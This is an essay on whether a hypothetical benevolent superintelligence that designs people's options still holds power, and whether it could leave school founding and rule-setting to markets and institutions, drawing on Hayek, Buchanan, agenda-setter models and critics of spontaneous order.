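# Leaving people's options to markets and institutions under a superintelligence

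## What it would mean to leave the making of options to others

A superintelligence is a hypothetical AI far more capable than any human or human institution at nearly every task. Suppose one exists, is benevolent, and wants people to run their own lives. It might draw up good options, describe them honestly and let each person pick, without ever overruling anyone. An option here is something a person could actually choose, such as a job, a school, a product, a community or a way of life.

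That policy leaves the superintelligence with a good deal of power. Whoever decides what people can choose from largely decides what they end up with, even without forcing anyone. A single agent in that position is a menu designer. The superintelligence could try to give up that position by letting markets, competing providers and human institutions produce the options. The effect would depend on what exactly it hands over.

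Suppose a region of 10,000 families needs schools. In one version, the superintelligence studies the families and offers five schools, all of them good, and each family picks one. In the other, it only sets rules under which anyone may found a school, and teachers, parents, congregations and companies found them. Every family chooses freely among the existing schools in both versions, but the versions differ in who decided which schools would exist.

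### How a menu steers people who choose freely

Tristan Harris, a former design ethicist at Google, compared technology designers to magicians, who arrange the menu so that they win whatever the spectator picks. Harris wrote, in a piece that Boing Boing (2016) excerpted, that people given a menu rarely ask what is missing from it. His complaint concerns inattentive choosers and a menu-maker who stands to gain from them.

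Political economists have a more exact account of the same power, which also works on attentive people. Romer and Rosenthal (1978), in *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo*, modelled a vote on public spending in which only one body, the agenda setter, can make a proposal. Voters can accept the proposal or take the fallback, the level of spending that applies if they refuse. Everyone votes, and votes for the option they prefer. The setter knows their preferences and wants the largest budget it can get.

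Suppose the median voter would like to spend 100, and every voter dislikes overspending by a given amount exactly as much as underspending by the same amount. If the fallback is 40, the median voter will accept anything up to 160, because 160 is no further from 100 than 40 is. For any fallback *q* below 100, the setter can obtain 200 − *q*, so a fallback of 90 yields 110, and a fallback of zero yields 200, which the voters freely approve even though it is twice what the median voter wants. Romer and Rosenthal prove more generally that lowering the fallback never leads to a smaller approved budget, so long as the fallback lies below the median voter's ideal.

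The setter's power comes from the sole right to propose, so a benevolent superintelligence in that role would have just as much, though it would use that power for something other than enlarging a budget. The parallel with the five schools is looser in one respect, because each family chooses for itself instead of being bound by a majority. But the family must still take one of the five or go without a school, which is a poor fallback.

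What people choose depends on more than which options exist. Thaler, Sunstein and Balz (2012), in *Choice Architecture*, use the term "choice architect" for anyone who organizes the context in which people make decisions. Choice architecture is that context, which consists of the options on offer, their order, and the default, or what a person gets by doing nothing. In the paper's invented example of a school cafeteria, children eat more of the food at eye level or at either end of the line, and the director has to arrange the food somehow. The paper also distinguishes a restaurant's chef, who decides what food to serve, from the person who lays out the menu.

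A superintelligence that offered five schools would decide what the schools are, which one heads the list, and where a child goes if the parents never reply. If it left only the first decision to others, it would still have some influence through the other two. Thaler and colleagues report that Illinois requires drivers to answer a question about organ donation when they renew a licence, and that 60% sign up, compared with a national average of 38%. A comparison between one state and the whole country cannot show how much of that gap the question caused, but it does suggest that whoever controls the enrolment form has a meaningful influence on what people choose.

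### Grown orders and made orders

If many people start schools and many families choose among them, a pattern will result that no one arranged. The economist Friedrich Hayek spent much of his career studying such patterns. His *Law, Legislation and Liberty* (1973) defines an order as a state of affairs in which knowing one part allows people to form expectations about the rest that have at least a good chance of being correct. Hayek used two Greek words for the ways an order can come about. A *taxis* is a made order, in which someone puts the elements in their places or directs their movements. His example is an army's order of battle. A *kosmos* is a grown order, which forms as many people respond to their own circumstances.

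The more usual English terms are constructed order and spontaneous order. A constructed order is one that someone with authority over its final form makes on purpose. A spontaneous order arises from many people's actions without a designer. Language is the standard example, and market prices are another. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Friedrich Hayek*, Hayek thought that believing an authority must set the price of rice is like believing an authority must choose the word for it. He valued spontaneous orders chiefly because they use knowledge that no single mind holds.

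The idea is much older than Hayek. The Scottish philosopher Adam Ferguson, in *An Essay on the History of Civil Society* (1782), wrote that nations stumble upon establishments that are "the result of human action, but not the execution of any human design". *Ferguson and the Unintended Emergence of Social Order* explains that he was rejecting the view that social institutions come from the foresight of a great legislator. In his account, people take each step without seeing where it will lead. A superintelligence might see much further and would then come close to being the legislator whose existence Ferguson doubted, so arguments that rely on people's inability to foresee the future may not apply to it.

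Ferguson's phrase is also easy to misread. Sternberg (2021), writing for Econlib, objects that the phrase does not distinguish an order from its parts, which people may well have designed. Every school in the region is a constructed order with a head who decides the timetable. In the open version, nobody decides how many schools there are, what kinds they are, or how the 10,000 families spread among them. Hayek made the same point about society at large, where families, farms, firms and governments are organizations inside a wider spontaneous order.

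For Sternberg, the defining feature of a spontaneous order is the absence of a coordinator who settles the outcome. Consent does not make an order spontaneous. A business partnership is a constructed order even though the partners join voluntarily, and the five schools would be one even if all 10,000 families gladly accepted them. An order can also be constructed when its outcome surprises everyone, as when a committee follows an agreed procedure and ends with a compromise that none of its members wanted. Leaving options to "human institutions" may therefore still mean leaving them to a coordinator. If the superintelligence handed its list of five schools to an elected school board, people would be making the options again, but a single body would still decide them for the whole region.

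The word "spontaneous" is also ambiguous. In *The Tradition of Spontaneous Order*, Barry (1982) notes that writers use it both for a pattern that emerges from uncoerced actions and for laws and institutions that have survived a kind of natural selection. The price system coordinates a market, but Barry sees no obvious equivalent for law and warns that undesigned evolution can run into dead ends. So a superintelligence could trust families and founders to produce a good range of schools and still have doubts about the school law the region inherited.

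### Three levels of decision

The economist James Buchanan used a game of poker to explain the difference between choosing rules and choosing under rules (quoted in Vanberg 2015, *Constitutional Political Economy*). The players must first agree on the rules, and then they choose how to play within them. Buchanan called the choice of rules constitutional. The constitutional level of any order is the level at which someone settles its rules, such as who owns what, what counts as harm and who may enter.

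Poker players write their own rules, so the question of who has the right to rewrite them hardly comes up. It does come up when the author of the rules may be a superintelligence. Three levels of decision are then worth keeping apart:

- making the options, for instance founding a school, choosing its language of instruction and hiring its teachers;
- setting the rules under which others make options, for instance what a founder must prove before opening;
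- deciding who may change those rules, whether the superintelligence alone, an elected assembly or the families by a vote.

The political scientist Elinor Ostrom (2005) similarly distinguishes operational, collective-choice and constitutional-choice levels, but she reserves "constitutional" for the highest level, while Buchanan uses it for any choice of rules. McGinnis (2020), in *Updated Guide to IAD and the Language of the Ostrom Workshop*, says in shorthand that governance determines "who can do what to whom, and on whose authority", which brings in the highest level.

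In Oregon in the 1970s, local school boards proposed school budgets, but state law set the fallback that applied if voters rejected them. According to Romer and Rosenthal, the fallback was tied to what the district had spent in 1916, raised by 6% for every year since. A board could not change that amount, though its bargaining position depended on it. The rule changed in 1987. According to Corcoran, Romer and Rosenthal, in *The twilight of the setter*, the fallback had often been zero or very low before then, but from 1987 to 1990 it was at least the previous year's spending in cash terms. The new rule sharply limited the boards' ability to win approval for large budgets by threatening voters with the fallback.

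In Oregon, then, a decision about rules took away much of the power that came with making the proposal. So a superintelligence that stopped making options but kept control of the rules might give up less power than it appeared to.

Over time, control over amending the rules matters just as much as control over writing them. Suppose the superintelligence writes the region's school rules once and gives an elected assembly the right to change them. Its influence will fade as the assembly amends them. If the superintelligence keeps that right, it could change the terms for any new school a year after it opens, so founders will plan around its wishes even if it never changes anything.

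### Three roles for a superintelligence

Cosmos Institute's *The Philosophical Roots of Decentralized AI* uses Hayek's terms to present AI as a choice between *taxis*, a made order, and *cosmos*, a spontaneous one. The essay firmly advocates *cosmos*, partly on the ground that people who delegate one decision after another gradually lose the ability to decide. The choice is less stark than the essay suggests, because a firm is a made order that operates inside a market, and a superintelligence could also operate inside an order it does not direct. It could be one provider among several or a referee, or it could be absent.

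| Role | Who founds schools | Who sets the rules | Who may change the rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Menu designer, for comparison | The superintelligence | The superintelligence | The superintelligence |
| One provider among several | The superintelligence and others | People | People |
| Referee | Others | The superintelligence, or people whose rules it applies | Either |
| Absent | Others | People | People |

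If the superintelligence were one provider among several, it would run its own schools under rules it did not write, and anyone could open a rival. But its schools might be far better than the rest. If nine in ten of the region's 10,000 families chose them, all the other schools would share the remaining 1,000, and a founder who needed 200 families would have to attract a fifth of those. Most of the options would then still come from the superintelligence, even though it had shut nobody out.

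A referee checks licences, settles disputes and applies the rules, which it may also have written, but it doesn't offer any schools itself. Hayek noted in *Kinds of Order in Society* (1964) that enforcing the rules of a spontaneous order takes an organization, and that improving them may also be an organized task. The referee's power depends on how the rules are worded. It has little to decide if every classroom must have two exits, but much more if no school may harm its pupils, because it must then decide what counts as harm.

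An absent superintelligence neither founds schools nor maintains the rules, so the region's existing laws, wealth and habits determine who can found one. Absence may also be hard to achieve. If people believe the superintelligence would return in an emergency, founders may take risks because they expect to be rescued. The superintelligence would also still have decided for itself when to withdraw and what would bring it back.

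### What the rules for new schools have to settle

In the open version of the schools example the superintelligence is a referee that also writes the rules. "Anyone may found a school" is not yet a rule that anyone could apply. At a minimum, the superintelligence still has to settle:

- funding: who pays for a place, whether a school may charge extra, and where the money for a building comes from before the first pupil arrives;
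- licensing: who may open a school, what they must teach, and how small a school may be;
- admission: who gets the places when a school has more applicants than it can take;
- closure: who decides that a school has failed, and where its pupils go the next morning.

None of these has a neutral setting. If families pay the whole cost, the poorest of the 10,000 will have few schools open to them. If a public fund pays the same sum for every child, founders do best by enrolling children who are cheap to teach. A minimum size of 300 pupils rules out a village school, while having no minimum lets in founders who are likely to fail within the year. If schools may select by examination, the popular ones choose the families. The closure rule also determines the fallback, which can greatly affect the terms people accept, as Oregon's voters found.

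A superintelligence that wrote these rules would not have picked any of the schools itself, but it might have a fair idea of which schools the rules would produce. Could other people, working through markets and institutions, make the options as well as the superintelligence would? And if it only sets the rules, is it still designing the options people choose from?

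## The argument from dispersed knowledge

Suppose the superintelligence could study the region's 10,000 families, work out which schools people would found over the next ten years, and open exactly those next month. The families would get the same range of schools sooner, and no child would have to attend a school that failed along the way. Leaving the work to founders would then look like a slow way of reaching the same result.

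Two arguments suggest that a superintelligent planner could not provide a good range of schools, and writers often conflate them. The first is that the facts a good range of schools depends on are scattered among thousands of people, and a planner cannot collect them. The second is that some of those facts do not exist until people found schools and choose among them. *Competition as an Ambiguous Discovery Procedure* (Witt 2013) draws a matching distinction between Hayek's claim that competition makes the best use of the knowledge people already have and his claim that it creates new knowledge. The difference matters because greater intelligence might overcome the difficulty of collecting facts and still not help with facts that do not exist yet.

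### Knowledge of time and place

*The Use of Knowledge in Society* (Hayek, 1945), the classic statement of the informational argument, begins with a problem economists had already solved. If a planner knows everyone's preferences, all the available resources and every method of production, finding the best use of the resources is a matter of logic. In the solution, the rate at which one resource can replace another without loss must be the same in all their uses.

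For example, suppose two schools each use teaching hours and classroom hours. The first would give up three classroom hours for one more teaching hour, and the second would give up only one. If the second school gives the first a teaching hour in return for two classroom hours, each school is one classroom hour better off by its own judgment. Swaps like this can help both schools until they are willing to trade classroom hours for teaching hours at the same rate.

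Hayek objected that nobody gives planners the two rates that would let them order the swap. He accepted that a panel of experts might hold the best scientific knowledge, but he thought most economic decisions depend on more ordinary knowledge, which he called knowledge of the particular circumstances of time and place. His examples include a shipper who fills the empty holds of tramp steamers and an estate agent who knows of temporary opportunities. In the region, a caretaker might know that the church hall stands empty on weekdays, and a neighbour might know that a retired engineer would teach two mornings a week if someone drove her.

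Hayek gave two reasons why such facts do not reach a central office in usable form. Statistics lump together things that differ in place and quality, and those differences may determine the right decision. The facts also change from day to day, so a planner cannot draw up one plan and keep to it. A manager, for example, has to make new arrangements whenever a supplier fails to deliver. Hayek therefore concluded that the person on the spot should make the decisions.

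The engineer's neighbour has the opposite problem of knowing nothing about the demand for engineers elsewhere. Hayek's answer was the price system, which he explained with tin. Suppose a new use for tin appears, or a mine closes. The price rises, so people who use tin economize on it. Some switch to substitutes, whose prices rise in turn. Tens of thousands of people adjust in the right direction, though hardly any of them know why the price rose. They only need to know that tin has become scarcer, which they can learn from its price.

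Hayek wrote that it was "just conceptually possible" for a single mind with all the dispersed information to have reached the same solution as the market.

Hayek was joining what is now called the socialist calculation debate. In 1920 the economist Ludwig von Mises had argued that socialism could not allocate resources rationally, because machines and materials would have no genuine market prices if nobody owned them privately. Oskar Lange and Abba Lerner replied in the 1930s that a planning board could set prices itself. In Lange's scheme the board would raise a price if there was a shortage and lower it if there was a surplus. According to *Knowledge, Discovery, and Prices*, Mises and Hayek asked how even a benevolent planner could get the information it needed, while the socialists used models that took most of that information as given. A superintelligence's powers of observation might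 therefore answer Hayek, but its benevolence does not, because he had already assumed a benevolent planner.

### Competition as a search for unknown facts

Hayek extended the argument in a 1968 lecture, translated as *Competition as a Discovery Procedure* (2002). He argued that nobody would hold a race or an examination if they knew the result beforehand. Competition between producers is likewise worth having only because it reveals facts that nobody yet knows, including how scarce things are and even which things are goods. Lange's board could find a workable price for a place at any school on its list, but someone would first have to think of a school that teaches in a forest, and then find out whether any family wanted it.

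People could not report all they know, even to a planner they trusted, because much of it is tacit knowledge, which they use but cannot fully put into words. A good teacher can see that a class has stopped following without being able to list the signs. Hayek thought that a large part of what people know is an ability to notice certain conditions, and that they can use this ability well only when prices show them what others want and how urgently.

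Hayek admitted that this theory is hard to test. An observer would already have to know the facts competition was meant to find in order to measure how much it fails to discover. Observers can only check whether societies that rely on competition discover more than societies that do not, and Hayek believed history clearly showed that they do. However, every planner in that history was human, so it provides little evidence about a superintelligence.

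Hayek also conceded more in the lecture than in the 1945 essay. He wrote that if anyone knew all the facts, competition would be a very wasteful way of adjusting to them. A market produces less than people could produce if someone entered into a computer everything that anyone knew or could come to know. He thought it unfair to hold the market to that standard, because no known method could reach it, and said the market should be compared with the other methods available. A superintelligence would be a new method, so the comparison would have to be made again. Hayek also said that searching through competition has considerable costs, and in the region some of those would fall on children whose schools closed.

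### When local knowledge can travel

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025), in *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, make that comparison for AI that can do all the cognitive work people can. They argue that AI turns local knowledge into something a distant office can own and copy. Software can digitize old records, extract experts' rules of thumb from transcripts and eye-tracking, and find patterns that no person could list. Some of Hayek's own examples of local advantage have reversed. Walmart's head office, with its detailed sales data, may now know more than a local shopkeeper about half-empty trucks, surplus stock and which customers are loyal to peppermint ice cream.

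The model has a headquarters and two local managers, who might each run a café in a chain. The three parties first agree on who will own the cafés. Each then makes an effort that no contract can specify, such as learning what the neighbourhood likes to eat. Finally, they divide the proceeds by the Shapley value, which pays each party the average of what it adds across all the orders in which the three could have joined. A manager who owns a café can still run it if talks with headquarters break down, and so has more reason to make the effort.

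The two managers cannot work together without headquarters. Of the six orders in which the three can join, a given manager joins last in two, joins when only headquarters is there in one, and joins before headquarters in three. The manager's reward for a little more effort is therefore one-third of what the effort adds when all three work together, plus one-sixth of what it adds when the manager works with headquarters alone, plus one-half of what it adds when the manager works alone. If headquarters owns the café, the effort adds nothing when the manager works alone.

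Central ownership has an advantage of its own, which is that headquarters can coordinate the two cafés. Let λ be the factor by which coordination multiplies the value of a manager's effort, and let α be the share of that value, before coordination, which a manager can realize without headquarters. The part of the manager's reward that depends on ownership is then proportional to λ/6 under central ownership, and to 1/6 + α/2 under local ownership. The central figure is larger when

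λ > 1 + 3α.

Headquarters also has more reason to invest when it owns the cafés, so this condition is enough to make central ownership more productive. If a manager could realize a fifth of the value alone, coordination would have to raise the value of effort by more than 60% to meet the condition.

In Hayek's case, a café is useless without knowledge that only its manager has. Even if headquarters owns both cafés, it can use only one of them when only one manager cooperates, so the advantage of coordination no longer favors central ownership. Central ownership then only removes the manager's fallback, which means local ownership always produces more. If AI lets headquarters acquire the manager's knowledge, the condition above applies again, and central ownership produces more wherever coordination matters enough.

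Limited computing power has a similar effect. If there are *N* local businesses and headquarters can handle only *K* of them, the condition becomes

λ > (*N*/*K*) × (1 + α(*N* + 1)/(*N* − 1)).

With 100 businesses and α again at a fifth, λ must exceed about 6 if headquarters can handle 20 of the businesses, but only about 1.2 if it can handle all of them. A superintelligence could presumably handle nearly all of them, so the threshold would be close to 1.2.

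The model predicts larger firms, more concentrated industries and less freedom for local managers. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig find early signs of all three. In the 1980s, Mrs. Fields Cookies used a central computer system to tell each shop when to mix dough, which varieties to push and when to hand out free samples. In American retailing, the share of the four largest firms rose from under 15% in the 1970s to over 40%. Most of this evidence comes from ordinary information technology, and industries also concentrate for other reasons, so it supports the model only loosely. It also concerns running existing businesses, and a head office that can do this well may not know what new kinds of business a town needs.

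Brynjolfsson and Hitzig also describe conditions under which decisions would stay dispersed:

- Some knowledge may resist codification, such as manual skill, the reading of faces, rare cases with little data and very unusual tastes.
- Signals take time to travel, and even machines cannot write contracts for every contingency, so a rover on Mars has to act without waiting for Earth.
- Laws may require human decisions, or people may simply want a human judge, coach or therapist.

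They concede that the point about codification assumes a lasting human advantage, which by definition people would mostly not have over a superintelligence. Communication delays would spread decisions among many machines but leave none to the region's families. But better information does not weaken the wish for humans to make the decisions. If parents value a school partly because other parents founded it, an otherwise identical school founded by the superintelligence is a different option.

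### Can a central mind learn what people cannot say?

McCord argues in the Cosmos Institute essay that no central authority, human or AI, could ever gather this knowledge, because it exists only in dispersed local practice and in the habits of particular people. McCord adds that supercomputers would not have ended the Soviet Union's bread lines.

This goes too far if it means that nobody can learn knowledge that its holder cannot put into words. Apprentices often learn such knowledge by watching and trying. The essay allows that AI agents could absorb people's tacit knowledge by taking part in markets, and a superintelligence could presumably be an apprentice to every teacher in the region at once.

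A narrower version of McCord's claim is harder to dismiss. The superintelligence can learn from local practice only while the practice continues. If it used everything it had learned from the region's independent teachers to replace their schools with its own, it would keep learning, but only from schools it had designed, and its record of what independent teachers know would start to go out of date.

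Learning by observation also intrudes on people's privacy, a drawback that the economic model omits. To discover that three families would share the school run, the superintelligence might have to listen to conversations in their kitchens. With a notice board or a price, the families would reveal the same fact when they chose to act on it, and would reveal little else about themselves. A superintelligence that wanted people to run their own lives could have good reason to rely on notice boards and prices even if it could find out more by watching.

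### A simulated planner against two simulated markets

A simulation from June 2026 appears to support the planner. *Testing Centralized and Polycentric Computational Planning* (Fernández Salguero, 2026) examines a program that generates artificial economies with 150 industries and 140 firms. In each economy, a planner sets production from imperfect estimates of demand. An ordinary market and a second market with stronger hedging and price smoothing face the same demand. The program scores all three on a weighted sum of eleven failures, such as unmet demand, inequality and violations of rights, so a lower score is better. Over ten economies, the planner's mean score was 0.10, against 0.27 for the market with stronger hedging and 0.31 for the ordinary one. The planner had the lowest score in every economy and under every set of weights.

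Fernández Salguero argues that this does not show planning to be better, because several design choices favoured the planner:

- The planner used the table showing what each industry needs from the others, while the firms did not.
- In a typical economy 61 of the 150 industries had no firm at all, and no firm could enter them.
- The program set the planner's violations of rights to zero in advance.
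- The planner followed a rule that protected essential goods, which the scoring rewarded, and the markets had no such rule.

The planner also received a summary of hidden local information, which Hayek doubted a planner could get. The exercise does show that the arithmetic of planning is easy. A related test solved the basic production equations for 2,600 industries in under a hundredth of a second.

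The simulation's list of goods never changes, which is the omission that matters most here. Innovation enters only as a penalty that rises when conditions are unstable, and neither the planner nor any firm can discover a new product. Fernández Salguero proposes a better test in which the planner and the firms would search for new technologies and learn from failures. The current simulation covers only the supply of known goods, so it doesn't address the part of the region's question that concerns schools nobody has thought of yet.

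### Choices that form in the choosing

The argument from creation starts from the points Hayek conceded, though the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy attributes a version of it to Hayek himself. On that reading, trading continuously creates the information in prices, so prices do more than record facts that a planner might have found by other means. For example, a buyer who thinks a product is too expensive may stay at home, see it selling fast, and realize that she would rather pay the price than go without. There was no fact about what she would pay until she realized this.

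Buchanan gave the argument its most radical form in a one-page note of 1982, *Order Defined in the Process of its Emergence*. He was responding to Barry's remark, in *The Tradition of Spontaneous Order*, that spontaneous orders look like the product of an omniscient designing mind. Buchanan thought that defenders of the market who talk this way give the game away. His reasoning runs as follows:

1. Economists usually say that an omniscient designer could copy the market's result by command, if it knew everyone's resources and everyone's utility function, which is a ranking of all possible outcomes by how much the person prefers them.
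2. This assumes that people carry complete utility functions around with them. If they did, they would make no genuine choices, and the market's only advantage would be that it saves information.
3. In fact people form their preferences as they choose. An economist can describe their choices afterwards as if they had been maximizing something, but that something came out of the choosing.
4. People therefore do not know what they will choose until they enter the process.
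5. So not even an omniscient designer could know those choices beforehand. Buchanan regarded this as a matter of logic, and allowed only one exception, which is that people might have no free will.

Suppose a mother at first wants a school with strict examinations. She visits three schools, talks to a music teacher at one of them, meets two other families who are also dissatisfied, and eventually helps found a school built around an orchestra. On Buchanan's view, a complete description of her mind at the start would contain no preference for that school, so a designer who read the description perfectly would have built her one with strict examinations.

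Buchanan also held in the note that the order of a market is by definition the outcome of voluntary exchange, so without the exchange there is no such order to copy. He connected this with a distinction in moral philosophy between judging an arrangement by its results and judging it by the process that produced them.

Buchanan and Vanberg (1991), in *The Market as a Creative Process*, related these ideas to the chemist Ilya Prigogine's work on systems that take in energy and whose starting point does not determine how they develop. They wanted economics to give up the determinism it had borrowed from older physics and to treat the market as open-ended. They called the market process "nonteleological", meaning that it has no goal. In Buchanan's view, as described in *Ignorance and Humility* (2025), only the people in a market have goals. If that is right, the market has no end point that the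 superintelligence could calculate and jump to.

In *Constitutional Implications of Radical Subjectivism* (2002), the two economists granted that universal benevolence could solve the problem of motives and that omniscience in its usual sense could solve the problem of knowledge. But they argued that even perfect altruists who know everything about the present have to live in real time, and their knowledge does not include the future.

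They also limited the claim to creative choices, which bring into being something of value that did not exist before, even as a possibility waiting to be noticed. Many other choices are reactive, and people respond to changed circumstances in ways an observer can predict within limits. Anyone may choose creatively, though at any moment many people do not. On this account, a superintelligence could foresee that the region will need more school places for six-year-olds if more children are born, and could supply them as well as any founder, but it would do less well than a founder at creating the school built around an orchestra.

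The 2002 paper draws a further conclusion that makes the original comparison harder to state. If people's valuations form as they choose, there is no fixed scale on which to rank what the superintelligence would provide against what founders would. Families who had spent ten years with one set of schools might care about somewhat different things from families who had spent ten years with the other. Buchanan and Vanberg therefore judged economic systems by features such as the freedom to enter and leave occupations, rather than by total value.

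### Simulating the choosers

One reply is that a good enough predictor could run the process in advance. It could simulate the mother, the music teacher and the other two families, let the simulated people meet and talk, and see what they founded. The mother would not need to have a preference for an orchestra school on the first morning for this to work. Similarly, one person can work out a long sum before another does, even if the answer has never been written down.

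This reply exposes a gap between the fourth and fifth steps of Buchanan's note. Even if people do not know their own future choices, someone else might be able to. A man may not know what he will order until he reads the menu, while his wife knows he will have the fish. The rest of the argument therefore depends on the exception for free will, and how much support that exception can give depends on what free will is.

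If a free choice is one that no earlier state of the world settles, then no predictor can be certain of it, however intelligent. Many philosophers hold that a choice is free when it comes from the person's own reasons, even if someone who knew those reasons could foresee it. On that view, the superintelligence could predict the mother's choice without making her less free, and the impossibility disappears. Buchanan assumes the first view in his note and gives no argument for it. The 2002 paper leaves room for a good deal of prediction, because it places human choice somewhere between a world whose present already contains the whole future and one in which any state could follow any other.

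Even on the first view, a predictor could work with probabilities. Suppose it foresaw each family's choice of school with 99% accuracy, and its errors were independent. It would be wrong about roughly 100 of the 10,000 families, which would hardly affect how many places the region needed. Yet the chance that it was right about every family would be far less than one in a trillion trillion, and the effects of an error could grow. If one of the 100 misjudged families would have founded a school that others went on to copy, the region's schools could look quite different ten years later. A very good predictor might therefore produce a plausible range of schools that differed from the one the families would have ended up with.

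Brennan and Buchanan came close to treating the problem as one of limited capacity. They wrote in *The Reason of Rules* (1985), quoted by the blogger DBx in *Quotation of the Day* (2017), that predicting the gains from a market would take "all the creative imagination currently spread over the entire set of economic agents". No human analyst has that much imagination, but a superintelligence might, and the passage gives no reason why it could not.

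To get the founders' inventions right, such a simulation might have to reproduce their thinking in so much detail that the simulated founders were themselves people making choices. The inventions would then still come from a decentralized order, but one inside a computer, with participants whose consent nobody had sought. A cruder simulation would avoid this, but it would probably be least reliable about the inventions, which were the reason for running it.

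Buchanan's claim about definition holds even if the superintelligence predicts perfectly. If twelve parents would have founded a school next year, and the superintelligence opens the same school next month, down to the timetable, the parents get their school without having made it. They do not own it, they have not learned how to start another, and the next thing they would have tried may never occur to them. They have lost little and gained a year if only the quality of the schooling matters, but if it also matters that people run their own lives, the superintelligence has taken over part of what it meant to leave to them.

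## Whether an order with designed rules is still undesigned

If a superintelligence wrote the rules for founding schools but founded none itself, it would still have designed those rules deliberately. Hayek believed that the order that develops under such rules could nevertheless be spontaneous. Some of his readers, including several who share his politics, think that conclusion is unjustified. Their dispute concerns rule-makers in general, such as parliaments, which cannot predict in detail what people will do under their rules.

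### Hayek's case for made rules

*Cosmos and Taxis*, a chapter of Hayek's *Law, Legislation and Liberty*, distinguishes the origin of an order from the origin of its rules. Hayek thought that most rules of morals and custom had developed without design, and that legislators had made only some of the rules of law. But he allowed that an order could be spontaneous even if its rules were "entirely the result of deliberate design", because the outcome would always depend on circumstances that the rule-maker "did not and could not know".

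He illustrated the point with a school experiment. Someone who holds a magnet under a sheet of paper scattered with iron filings can predict the general shape of the chains they will form, but not which chain a given filing will join, because that depends on the filing's weight, position and smoothness. A rule-maker likewise controls the general character of an order, but the details depend on facts that only the participants know.

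Hayek required the rules of a spontaneous order to be independent of any particular purpose and to apply to an unknown number of people and future cases. The rules may differ between classes of people, provided they pick nobody out by name. For example, they could require every school to hold a year's running costs in reserve, but they could not tell the school on Mill Lane to take twenty more pupils. Hayek thought such isolated commands could only disrupt a spontaneous order. The school has already adjusted its staff, rooms and fees to one another using knowledge that whoever issues the command lacks.

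A rule can meet these conditions and still target one person or institution without naming it. For example, a special levy on schools that have a thatched roof, a river frontage and fewer than 40 pupils might fall on only one school.

### A constitution drafted by a critic of design

In the third volume of *Law, Legislation and Liberty* (1979), Hayek tried to close that gap with a model constitution. He thought existing parliaments had confused making general rules with running the government, until "law" meant whatever a majority had voted for. His constitution gives these jobs to separate bodies. A Governmental Assembly, elected on party lines, runs public services but can coerce people only as the general rules allow. Only a Legislative Assembly can change those rules, and a court decides whether what it passes counts as law.

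Citizens would vote for the Legislative Assembly once in their lives, in the year they turned 45, choosing among people their own age. Members would serve for fifteen years, could not stand again, and would then take secure posts such as lay judge. Hayek wanted legislators who would not need to please a party or win another election. Their work would include setting enforceable rules on health, safety and production, so they would presumably also set the rules for opening a school. A 30-year-old whose child was starting school could not vote on the matter for fifteen years, after the child had left school.

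The basic clause would exclude any provision "intended or known to affect principally particular identifiable individuals or groups", such as the levy on the thatched school. The words "or known" make the clause much harder to satisfy for a rule-maker that knows a great deal about the people under its rules.

Critics found it odd that Hayek had written a constitution at all. His biographer Bruce Caldwell called it "as bald an example of rationalist constructivism as ever existed", using Hayek's own label for the belief that reason can plan a social order from the top. Hayek had said that he was proposing it only for countries without a firm constitutional tradition and for new international bodies, but those are the cases in which a designer would have to supply the most.

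Servant (2018), in *Spontaneous Growth, Use of Reason, and Constitutional Design*, says that many commentators see a contradiction between Hayek's view that institutions should grow and his view that someone must design a constitution. Servant argues that the two views complement each other. Moroni (2026), in *Evolution of institutions and orders of actions in Hayek*, makes this easier to believe by arguing that Hayek and his followers confused the two senses of "spontaneous" that Barry also distinguished. Designing a constitution conflicts only with leaving the rules to evolve. So a superintelligence that wrote the rules for schools in the region would stop school law there from evolving, but would still leave other people to found the schools.

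Jerram (2026), in *Democratic Capture by Sectional Interests*, criticizes Hayek's scheme on more practical grounds, using arguments about how interest groups capture a state. The arguments come from public choice theory, which applies economics to the conduct of voters and politicians. Most of Hayek's safeguards, including the long terms and the secure pensions, are meant to prevent such capture. They would add little to a superintelligence that no lobby could bribe, but its honesty would not settle how much it should be able to decide.

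### Sandefur's four problems

The lawyer Timothy Sandefur took the charge of contradiction much further in a December 2009 debate in Cato Unbound, an online journal of the libertarian Cato Institute. Sandefur defends free markets but thinks spontaneous order is the wrong foundation for them. His lead essay sets out four problems.

Sandefur began with the distinction between designed and undesigned order, which he said depends on how far back the observer stands. When an executive imposes a new way of handling paperwork, the policy looks designed to anyone inside the firm. To someone looking at the whole economy, it is one experiment among thousands. Judge Richard Posner had described the US Constitution as a plan that experts wrote, and the economist Donald Boudreaux had answered that its framers drew on long experience of the common law. Sandefur thought both were right. Hayek defended deliberate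 legal reforms on the ground that nobody had designed the system of rules "as a whole". Sandefur objected that nobody ever designs anything as a whole, so this defence would cover any reform.

His second problem was that if the distinction fails, it cannot give anyone a reason to reject a plan. He imagined an architect deciding where to put the paths on a college campus. A follower of Hayek advises him to wait a year, see where the students walk, and pave those routes. When the architect returns to lay the paths, the follower tells him to wait another year, because new students have arrived and the rooms have changed. The same reasoning would apply every year, so the architect could never pave anything. A superintelligence that turned the founders' best habits into licensing standards would face the same objection whenever it did so. Paving also affects where later students walk, so even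 rules copied from practice shape later practice.

The third problem is that Hayek's theory seems to leave critics with no basis for calling an evolved rule unjust, because he held that people's minds and morals are themselves products of social evolution. Hayek answered that critics can object when one rule is inconsistent with the others. Sandefur replied that making rules consistent doesn't make them just. Before the Civil War, for example, American judges sometimes made the law of slavery more consistent by treating slaves more thoroughly as property.

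Finally, even if people can recognize an unjust rule, removing it takes the kind of deliberate reform Hayek warned against. Hayek allowed judges to make piecemeal changes, but Sandefur saw no way to tell them from redesign. In *Lawrence v. Texas* (2003), the Supreme Court struck down a state law against private homosexual sex. One can describe that decision as overthrowing an ancient moral custom, or as a small step that made the law fit liberties Americans already recognized.

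### Who decides for the whole order

John Hasnas, a scholar of law and business, answered the first problem by asking whether an order has "a designated final decision maker". A constructed order, such as a firm, has one, and a spontaneous order, such as a market, does not. Hasnas agreed with Sandefur that spontaneity alone proves nothing about justice. He preferred spontaneous law because bad rules cause disputes, and the resulting lawsuits give courts a chance to try something else, whereas a legislature can entrench its mistakes. He thought Hayek had spent much of the book looking for a "square circle", a spontaneous order in which certain people have authority to make choices for everyone.

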